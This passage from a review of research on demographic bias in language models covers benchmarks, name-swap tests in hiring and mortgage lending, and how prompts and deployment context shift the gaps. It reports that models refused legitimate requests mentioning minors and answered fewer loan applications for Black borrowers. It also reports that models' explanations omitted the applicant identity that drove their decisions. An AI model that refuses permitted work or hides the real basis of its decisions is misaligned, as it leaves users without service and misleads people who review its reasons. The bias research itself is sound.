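Low accuracy explains the reversed order in law, where the Llama models look fairest. Their macro-F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, were between 12% and 25%, compared with 46% to 60% for the commercial models. A model that gets most cases wrong for everyone has little room to do worse for one group. A small gap between groups is therefore reassuring only if overall accuracy is acceptable, and a tester should always report both.

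A model can also score low on fairness for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 6,200 prompts in the text-message dataset. Mekky and colleagues found that it blocked legitimate requests containing words such as "minor" or "teenager", which they attribute to inconsistent safety filtering. In a service that assesses messages from people under stress, this would be a serious quality-of-service harm, because users who mention their age would get no assessment. BBQ would not reveal this problem, and if anything, a model that tends to hold back when an identity comes up would do well on its ambiguous questions.

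### The same identities in three tasks

As another shortcut, the shop might add identities to a general test of ability. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*. They gave models identities such as "female", "Hispanic" or "refugee" in three tasks, each closer to a real consequence than the last.

In the first experiment, the model was told that it was a woman, a refugee and so on, and given 1,800 questions from MMLU, a knowledge test. Comparing identities within each subject for four models took 720 statistical tests. Only five showed a significant difference, fewer than chance alone could have produced, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

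In the next task, the identity belonged to the user, who asked whether their answer to an MMLU question was right. There were more significant differences between male and female users here, and in all of them the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong.

Finally, the user asked what salary to request in a job interview in Denver. The job was junior or senior, in one of five fields, and the researchers repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. They also tended to suggest lower figures to refugees and higher ones to expatriates. The researchers then combined the identities with the highest average figures into one persona and those with the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 comparisons, models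 advised the "male Asian expatriate" to ask for significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee".

The salary question was the only one of the three tasks in which the models gave women advice that could cost them money. The grading task seemed to favour women, though being told a wrong answer is right probably doesn't benefit them much.

However, part of the contrast comes from the experiment's design. The identity belonged to the model in the first task and to the user in the other two. A dollar figure can also reveal a 2% difference, whereas right-or-wrong answers in a subject with 100 multiple-choice questions can reveal only large gaps in accuracy. MMLU isn't a bias benchmark, so the experiment provides no evidence about BBQ. But it does show that a convenient test with identities added can find no bias in models that treat people differently in a task with money at stake.

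Even closely related outputs can differ in the bias they show. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave five models male and female versions of the same résumés and asked each model for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a written recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, although some of that gap came from gendered wording in the résumés rather than from names and pronouns. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men.

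### Names in ordinary chats

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* makes the best case for a broad test. Unlike BBQ, it is based on real user requests. The researchers collected about 1.1 million first messages users had sent to ChatGPT and had a language model sort them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story, drafting a cover letter or debugging code. They then generated new replies to the same messages while changing the name the chatbot had on file for the user.

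A judge model read pairs of replies without seeing the users' names. It decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom. For example, one user asked for project ideas for "ECE", and the chatbot suggested either education or engineering projects. Giving the education projects to a woman and the engineering projects to a man would count as a stereotype. To allow for random variation in the replies, the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the rate of pairs that matched one.

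The result was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats for all six models tested. The quality of GPT-4o mini's replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. People's ratings agreed well with the judge model's on gender stereotypes (correlation 0.86) but less well on race, where the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic-sounding and white-sounding names. The findings on gender are therefore more trustworthy than those on race.

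A test this large can detect differences too small for a reader to notice. It can also show whether a change to a model has worked. The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred replies. Harmful gender stereotyping was lower afterwards in every task they checked, by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 overall. They had selected those tasks because they showed bias, but the tasks ranged from poems to medical advice. At least some of a model's bias therefore seems to be general, and training seems able to reduce it in many tasks at once. This is evidence against the view that bias in one deployment is unrelated to bias in others. It also fits the results for hiring in HALF, where BBQ scores distinguished very different models but not similar ones.

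Harmful stereotypes can be much more common in a particular task than on average, though. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, the rate was above 2%, more than twenty times the model's average over random chats. OpenAI's researchers broke the results down by task to show such differences, but the 66 tasks cover only about a third of the messages, and a company's use may well be in the rest.

Some uses are probably missing from the sample. OpenAI's policies prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people's safety, rights or well-being, and the researchers point out that people use chatbots to write their own résumés more than to screen those of others. So the sample has plenty of cover letters, but it can't show how the same model would behave as a recruiter. It also can't show how the model responds to dialect, because only the name changes between versions of each message.

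The measured bias also depends on how the chatbot learns the user's name. ChatGPT can store a name in its memory feature, or the user can enter it in a profile. The 66 tasks ranked almost the same by bias under both methods, with a correlation of 0.94, but the rates were roughly twice as high with the memory feature. A company that tested one method and deployed the other would have ranked the tasks nearly correctly but misjudged the size of its gap by a factor of about two, even with the same model, requests and names.

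### Few agent benchmarks measure fairness

A better general benchmark might already exist among the many built for agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for benchmarks that a government body could rely on before giving work to an agent. They examined 1,304 papers with the help of a language model whose classifications they had checked against those of experts.

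They had six criteria for a benchmark. Its tasks should be realistic, depend on one another as the steps of a real process do, and come from the public sector or face the same legal demands. Its results should include overall performance, cost and fairness, by which they mean parity between protected groups.

None of the benchmarks met all six criteria. This is less surprising given that the criteria describe an ideal, and Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately ignored how hard it would be to build. A private shop could do without public-sector tasks, but dropping that requirement would not solve its problem, because the benchmarks were weak both in their relevance to the public sector and in the measures they reported.

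One benchmark also probably can't supply a fairness measure for everyone. Rystrøm and colleagues note that the right definition depends on the setting. A system that sorts résumés may need to perform equally well for every group, while in other settings it matters more that the system performs well enough for each group. The shop would have to choose between these definitions for refunds before it could use any score to judge whether its agent was acceptable.

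## Name-swap tests in hiring, pay and lending

General benchmarks predict little about a particular task, so the shop has to run matched pairs on its own agent. Researchers have run many such pairs on language models acting as recruiters and loan officers, often changing only a name. Their results differ on which group the models favour, partly because the models differ and partly because the studies used different decisions and different ways of signalling identity.

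### One test from input to result

Employers already use software to screen applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao and colleagues cite the case as a reason to test the language models that now do similar work.

The researchers copied the design of the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, with models in place of employers. They started with 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four pairs of applicants for each. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, which came from the lists of distinctively Black and distinctively white names in the earlier field experiments. After they dropped advertisements with missing details, 24,024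 pairs remained.

The researchers gave each of fourteen models all 48,048 applications, one at a time. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen, a short first interview by telephone. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to 91% of applicants. In 953 pairs, only the applicant with the white-associated name got a yes. In 443 pairs, only the one with the Black-associated name did. The paired gap is therefore

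(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-associated names. This is almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among large employers. But the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while the model approved nearly everyone, so the impact ratio here is about 0.98 and looks harmless. The rejections look worse, because the model turned down roughly 10% of applicants with Black-associated names and 8% of the others.

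None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Seven clearly favoured Black-associated names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, which could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no significant gap. The table shows five of the fourteen models.

| Model | Share of "yes" | Race gap (points) | Yes for white-associated name only | Yes for Black-associated name only | Sex gap (points) |
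|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |

*Results from Gao and colleagues. Positive gaps favour white-associated or male names. The share of "yes" is from the race test.*

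GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap on race or sex, but changing the name changed its decision in 7.4% of race pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's changes went in both directions about equally. Gemma-4-31B changed its decision in few pairs, but nearly two thirds of those changes favoured the Black-associated name. The experiment has no control in which both names come from the same group, so it can't show how much of this is ordinary instability. Keita and colleagues point out that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee stability.

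The results for sex come from a further 48,048 pairs per model. Ten of the twelve later models in this part significantly favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest sex gap of any model but no significant race gap, so a good result on race does not rule out a gap on sex. Gao and colleagues report that the two gaps are correlated across models and suggest a common cause in training. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. In their published figures, it is about −0.07 among the other twelve models.

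This is a large and careful test of a rather artificial decision. The model received the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but no description of the work. It had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models. An employer's screening tool would probably have more information, including the company's instructions.

### Hired more often, paid less

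Name-swap tests can also measure outcomes other than phone screens. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models acting as hiring managers to rate each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire them, and offer a total pay figure. They used 120 real résumés and signalled sex either with common male and female names or with neutral names followed by pronouns.

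Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they rated women as better qualified. But five of the seven models, all except GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less pay. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, and the question about pay described a candidate they were already excited to hire. The higher hiring rate for women therefore can't explain the lower pay.

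The size of the pay gap depends on how the results are grouped. The paper's most striking figure, 89 cents for women for every dollar offered to men, comes from one model (Mistral), one industry (consulting) and one version of the instructions. Across all industries the gap was under 3 cents. The paper is based on a 2024 thesis and tested models that are now obsolete, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Its results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why a tester who records only hiring decisions can reach the wrong conclusion about pay.

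The salary gap in favour of men that Keita and colleagues found, described earlier, was $756 to $2,715 a year. They had filled in each of 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve times, once for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups.

Besides the name, the male and female versions differed in title (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), pronouns and description, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate these influences, the researchers took 300 résumés and also paired the male names, titles and pronouns with the female descriptions, and vice versa. When the model played an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models, but had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the model played a senior expert with fairness training, only Llama still showed an effect. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary by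 1.0% to 2.9% in every model and in both roles.

So much of the pay gap in this experiment came from the wording. That part still matters to employers, because real references and résumés may describe men and women differently. Testers would miss it if they swapped only the name, but if they swap everything, they can't attribute the whole gap to the name.

When the models listed jobs for a résumé, they put a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The lists for men and women had few exact job titles in common, but so did repeated answers to the same prompt. In a small check on GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the identical résumé overlapped by 0.517 on a scale where 1 means the same five titles, and lists for the male and female versions overlapped by 0.527. In written recommendations, the models described women as warmer and men as more assertive, but mostly because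 they repeated words from the résumés.

### Mortgage applications

Lenders also make two decisions, whether to lend and at what interest rate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from US public records and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores with two races. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and what rate to offer. Then they repeated the experiment with less direct cues to race.

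| How the application signals race | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with a larger Black population | No significant gap | 0.06 points |

*Results for GPT-4 Turbo from Bowen and colleagues. For names and cities, the comparison is between applications that carry the different cues.*

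The gap was larger for applicants with weaker credit. At a credit score of 654, with race stated, it was 13.3 percentage points in approval rates and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. On an average loan, that difference in interest would cost about $35,700 over thirty years. Differences in risk don't seem to justify the gap, because Black and white borrowers in a sample of real loans fell behind on payments at similar rates.

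Stating the applicant's race usually gives the clearest test result, but US lenders are not allowed to use race in their decisions. The figures from name swaps are therefore closer to what a deployed system might do.

Bowen and colleagues also ran the version that stated the borrower's race on seven other models that were current in April 2024. All eight models quoted Black applicants higher rates. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, approved every application, so a tester who looked only at approvals would have missed the difference in rates. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to 74% of the applications that described the borrower as Black and to nearly all that described the borrower as white. In a real service, that gap alone would be a quality-of-service harm, and leaving the unanswered cases out of the analysis would hide it.

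The same model can appear to favour one group on interest rates and another on approval. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave Mistral 7B a credit score and a stated race. At low scores, it quoted Black applicants higher interest rates but was more confident about approving them. The direction of the rate difference could also change with the amount of information. Command R, another open model, quoted Black applicants rates 0.97 points lower when given only race and credit score, and 0.23 points higher when given a full financial profile.

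A newer experiment with names found no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had Gemma-3-12B decide on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. It approved 27.27% of those with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, with the white-associated name approved in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. The test was precise enough to rule out a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found for names in GPT-4 Turbo. Two other open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, also showed no difference.

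To detect an agent that treats a whole neighbourhood badly, a tester has to change the neighbourhood instead of the name. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They presented each one twice to four small open models, once with the figures for its own area and once with those for a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. Only the percentage of minority residents and the area's relative income changed, with income kept within a 10% tolerance. Three of the models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic areas in New York.

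The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in denials. But when it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority area. For Hispanic areas in New York it cited the reason "Other" in 51.3% of these denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched white areas. An applicant can't fix or dispute "Other", and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the application contained no credit history.

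These gaps are probably larger than a real lender would see. The public records contain no credit scores, so the models had little financial information and may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues also sent the prompts in a format the models were not trained on. They used only applications that a real lender had denied, so the results may not apply to stronger applicants.

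Telling the model to be fair has had mixed effects on such gaps. In an experiment by Bowen and colleagues, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but casting the model as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1. Two of their three fairness instructions also made "Other" a more frequent reason for minority areas.

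Names can affect a loan application before anyone decides on it. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage paperwork. It adds payments from invented people to applicants' bank statements and checks whether the agents classify the money as foreign. On average, the rate was 58.3 points higher for payers with non-English names. The paper's own agent reduced the difference to 33.1 points, which is still large. An ordinary name swap would have missed this problem because it changes only the applicant's name.

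### What a name signals

If a name-swap test finds no gap, the model may be fair, or it may not have linked the names to demographic groups. Testers therefore need to check which groups people and the model associate with the names.

A first name alone can be a weak signal of race. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a field experiment with human employers, cites a survey by the sociologist Michael Gaddis for the names it used. On average, 75.0% of people perceived the Black first names as Black, and adding a typical Black surname raised this to 82.5%. When employers miss the cue, the measured gap shrinks. If an employer recognises the cue in three quarters of cases, discriminates by 4 points in those cases and treats applicants alike in the others, the test will show a gap of 3 points.

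Models seem to recognise the usual names more reliably. When Morla and colleagues asked four models about the names in their test, the models identified the intended race every time. The models in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, also classified every name as intended. The paper notes that this shows only that the models recognised the cue. Population data, such as birth or census records, are needed to establish whether a name signals a group in the outside world.

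*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models treat start-up founders, did neither check. Its 36 names were generated by ChatGPT so that they would reflect a language model's associations. This is a sensible way to get a cue that models detect, but the names may be stereotypical ones that few real founders have. With only three names for each combination of sex and origin, one unusual name could also distort the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each ethnic group.

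Their own check also found that the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions of the résumés almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and white applicants in that experiment is therefore closer to comparing résumés that clearly signal race with résumés that don't.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. Even a name that everyone recognises can also signal class, which is the most obvious complication. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a test of housing recommendations, took its names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and looked up how educated the mothers of children with those names tend to be. Eleven of the 18 white names were in the top quarter for their race, compared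 with none of the 14 Black names. A gap in recommendations between the two sets could therefore reflect class as well as race.

How much class matters may depend on the model. Morla and colleagues found that one model classified 93% of the Black-associated names as lower in status, while Qwen classified none of them that way. The same list of names can therefore test race and class together in one model and something closer to race alone in another. A model may also take Hispanic names as a sign of foreign origin, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret their Hispanic results as an effect of race.

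Other cues have the same weakness. In one version of their experiment, Cook and Kazinnik signalled race by the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young. Nearly all students at Brigham Young belong to the Mormon church, so the two universities also differ in religion.

If the shop's agent refuses Lakisha's refund because it takes her for poor, rather than because it takes her for Black, she still loses her money, and the paired gap measures that loss correctly. The cause matters more when the shop tries to repair the agent, or when someone wants to apply the result to Black customers with names like Emily. To separate race from class, a tester would need typically Black and typically white names that people perceive as equal in status.

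### Why the studies disagree about direction

Gao and colleagues think the gap changed direction because developers first overcorrected in training for an earlier bias in favour of white applicants, then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well, with a gap of 2.12 points towards white-associated names in 2023, 0.61 points towards Black-associated names in 2024 and no significant gap in 2026. But the results include only one model from before 2024, and the newest models are not all neutral. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, favoured Black-associated names by 1.60 points, the second-largest gap in that direction.

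Lending tests offer some support for the same idea. In the experiment by Bowen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus's approval rate was 9.8 points lower for applicants described as Black than for those described as white. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same company, favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by 6 points in the loan test of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which also stated ethnicity outright. The model's written reasoning mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of cases, so a lender who read the explanations would probably not have noticed. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding. One of its tasks was to score an application for a $10,000 consumer loan that stated the applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education.

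Other results don't fit a simple pattern across model generations. The old models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested mostly preferred to hire women, while GPT-3.5-turbo preferred men in the test by Gao and colleagues. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it evaluated leaned towards more stereotypically white names, as well as female, older and more popular ones. The paper describes its choice tasks as contrived, so this result may not carry over to real decisions, but it is recent evidence against a general reversal. Keita and colleagues also review earlier hiring studies with conflicting results. One found that models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, another found a preference for white women's names, and a third found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men.

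The clearest evidence that generation can't explain everything comes from a single model. Four of the experiments above tested Llama-3.1-8B.

| Experiment | Decision | Identity cue | Result for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Phone screen | Name | Favoured Black-associated names by 3.01 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Mortgage approval | Name | No significant gap |
| Cook and Kazinnik | Mortgage interest rate | Stated race | Quoted Black applicants 0.05 points more |
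| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage denial | Neighbourhood | Denied minority areas 12.0 points more often |

*The third row is for the full financial profile. The fourth is an average over states and groups.*

The age and training of the model are the same in every row. The task, the cue and the wording of the prompt all change at once, so the experiments can't show which matters most. The first two rows come closest to isolating the task, since both use names, and the gap disappears when the decision changes from a phone screen to a mortgage.

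Results also vary by model, but larger models are not consistently fairer. The larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant race gap in the hiring test. In Cook and Kazinnik's lending test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter version when the models were given only race and credit score, but a larger gap when they were given the full profile.

A company therefore can't infer the direction of its system's bias from the model's age or size, or from a test of the same model on another task, so it should check for bias in both directions. As Gao and colleagues argue, a screening tool that systematically favours Black applicants fails the requirement of equal treatment just as one that favours white applicants does.

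## How details of the deployment change the result

Most of the name-swap tests so far used short prompts containing little besides a role, an application and a question. A company that deploys a model usually adds a description of itself, rules about whom to accept and a format for the answer. Although these additions are the same for Emily and Lakisha, in some experiments they created a gap between the two, even in models that had looked fair without them.

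### Short scenarios and an instruction against bias

Early results suggested that adding a sentence or two to the prompt could nearly solve the problem of discrimination. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write 70 short scenarios that ended in a yes-or-no question about one person. The topics ranged from granting parole to approving a refund, and "yes" was always the better outcome for that person. The researchers either stated the person's age, race and sex or gave an age and a name, then recorded the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

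They compared groups by the log-odds of a yes, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of by its probability, p. If a model's answer is yes for 95% of people, no group's rate can be much higher than that, so a gap in percentage points would understate the model's preference. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%.

With no instruction against bias, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when only a name signalled it. Telling the model in the prompt that discrimination was illegal, or to decide as if it had never seen the protected characteristics, worked especially well. Either addition reduced the average difference to about 0.15 in log-odds, which is less than 4 percentage points at a probability of 50%. The decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the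 original ones, so the model still distinguished between cases much as before.

Tamkin and colleagues mostly tested one-paragraph descriptions, and they warned that using longer documents, such as résumés, or conversations could change the conclusions.

### The same résumés with a company's own text

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring. They took real résumés of IT workers and changed the name and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman. Seven models acted as screening agents and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the company should interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of them from Tamkin and colleagues.

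In the simple version, the prompt gave no details of the employer. In the realistic version, it described mid-level jobs at Meta in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, and included the text of Meta's careers page about its culture, which is ordinary corporate prose about moving fast, building awesome things and focusing on long-term impact.

| Model | Accepted, simple | Accepted, with Meta text | Race gap, simple | Race gap, with Meta text | Sex gap, simple | Sex gap, with Meta text |
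|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

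*Gaps in percentage points. Positive gaps favour Black or female applicants. Averages over the four instructions, calculated from the results of Karvonen and Marks.*

In the simple version, every model's average race gap was under 2 points. With Meta's text, all seven models favoured Black applicants, by as much as 11.6 points. The runs used between 108 and 120 résumés, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not the larger ones. The sex gaps also grew and favoured women, although GPT-4o already had a sex gap of nearly 4 points in the simple version. Gemma-2 changed much less than the others.

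Results also varied between instructions, which the averages don't show. One instruction warned that a language model might consistently favour one group "even with good intentions". With that warning and Meta's text in the prompt, Mistral still accepted 52.8% of the Black applicants and 39.8% of the white ones. For GPT-4o, the race gap ranged from 1.3 to 9.6 points depending on the instruction. A company that tested with only one instruction could therefore get a misleading result even if it used its own careers page.

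Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their realistic version still lacks parts of a real hiring process. For example, it usually has no detailed job description, which is probably the most important thing a recruiter would look at besides the résumé. All the résumés also come from one field. The experiment shows that adding context can create a gap, but it doesn't measure how large the gap would be at Meta or any other employer.

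### Reasoning, selectivity and forced choices

In a further experiment, Karvonen and Marks kept Meta's text but asked the model for one or two sentences of reasoning before its answer. They then also told the model that more than 200 people typically apply, that the company can interview only 10, and that the model should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of the profession.

| Model | Yes or no only | With reasoning | With reasoning and the selectivity rule |
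|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% accepted, gap 8 | 87% accepted, gap 0 | 47% accepted, gap 7 |
| GPT-4o | 59% accepted, gap 7 | 80% accepted, gap 4 | 20% accepted, gap 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reported | 84% accepted, gap 2 | 62% accepted, gap 8 |

*Race gaps in percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. All three versions include Meta's text. Calculated from the results of Karvonen and Marks, who used the older Claude model here because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity rule.*

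The paper describes the reasoning as eliminating the race gap, which is true for Gemini but not for GPT-4o. The reasoning also made both models much more lenient. When the selectivity rule made them strict again, Gemini's gap returned almost in full.

On average, every model accepted more than the limit of a tenth of the applicants. GPT-4o came closest to the limit, and with one of the instructions it accepted 12.6% of the Black applicants and 6.3% of the white ones. The impact ratio is 0.50, although the gap is only 6.3 percentage points. The effect of the selectivity rule alone is unknown because Karvonen and Marks always combined it with a company's text.

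In other experiments, asking models for reasons didn't reliably reduce gaps between groups. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore, with and without a request for two or three sentences of explanation. In head-to-head comparisons, the difference in win rates between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6.5 points without explanations and 7.2 with them. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, with no significant trend. So if a company's system will explain its decisions, the test should include explanations too.

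Sometimes the answer format determines whether a gap can appear. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao gave nine open models 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney that hinted at each applicant's background through interests and community work. When the models judged one applicant at a time, most of them shortlisted everybody, so they could show no gap. When they had to choose between two résumés, the ratio between selection rates was 0.39 in comparisons with Anglo applicants, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. But when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

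Chen and Xiao regard the 0.39 as an artefact of the forced choice, partly because the models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. That is a fair conclusion about what the models prefer when they are allowed to express no preference. But an employer with ten interview slots can't leave 200 applicants tied. If its system has to rank them, a very weak preference could decide many of the ties, and the applicants it disfavours would lose interviews.

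Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that many real systems force a choice. They built pairs of equally qualified candidates and tested nine models, including GPT-5, with and without the option to abstain. The models did not reliably abstain, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, some favoured Black and female candidates.

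### Explanations that omit the cause

Employers may not be able to catch such problems by reading the model's explanations. In conditions where the decisions showed a clear gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or sex. They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4, which had learned to reason at greater length before answering, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent identity, but its reasoning never mentioned that identity.

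In one of these cases, the résumé described about twenty years of technical work in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the experience was all in government but the skills were transferable, and it recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, the model gave the same military background and the résumé's dated format as reasons to reject him. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read only that one.

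*Biases in the Blind Spot* ran a more systematic version of this test, with résumés from the same source and a job description for a software engineer. A language model proposes features that might affect decisions, such as sex or fluency in Spanish, and writes versions of each application with and without them. The method reports a hidden bias if a feature significantly changes decisions but the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden bias in favor of women, and five had one in favor of applicants with Black-associated names. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. The paper attributes their smaller size to the models' reasoning, which fits the results for Gemini above.

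Of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open about identity, mentioning a race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage, as in university admissions, and sometimes mentioned the background but called it irrelevant. A model's explanation can therefore show that it detected someone's identity, but an explanation that omits identity is not evidence that identity had no effect on the answer.

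### Cues that remain without a name

Résumés can still signal an applicant's race after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. When the prompt included Meta's text, all four open models they tested favoured graduates of the historically Black colleges, by about 2 to 8 points on average. The colleges also differ in prestige, although the researchers chose pairs in the same cities with broadly similar academic standing.

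Hobbies, languages and volunteering can also reveal an applicant's background. Tan and colleagues used résumés without names, yet the models identified ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. Chen and Xiao gave every applicant the same language skills, and their models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. But this had almost no effect on scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer an applicant's background therefore won't necessarily use it when scoring.

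Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models by editing their activations. They found the directions that distinguish Black from white and male from female applicants, and moved each activation to the neutral midpoint along those directions. This brought the average gaps below 2.5 points, although one model still had a sex gap of 5.4 points with one instruction. The method requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

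### A Japanese hiring test and newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the main experiment. One of the closest later tests, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), was set in Japan and included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues converted 60 American résumés into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, which emphasises chronology and formal self-presentation more than individual achievement. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs at fictional Japanese companies.

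Applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Since the scores are whole numbers, this is about the same as giving one woman in six an extra point. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and nearly as strong in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's abstract reports it in all five models, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was not statistically significant.

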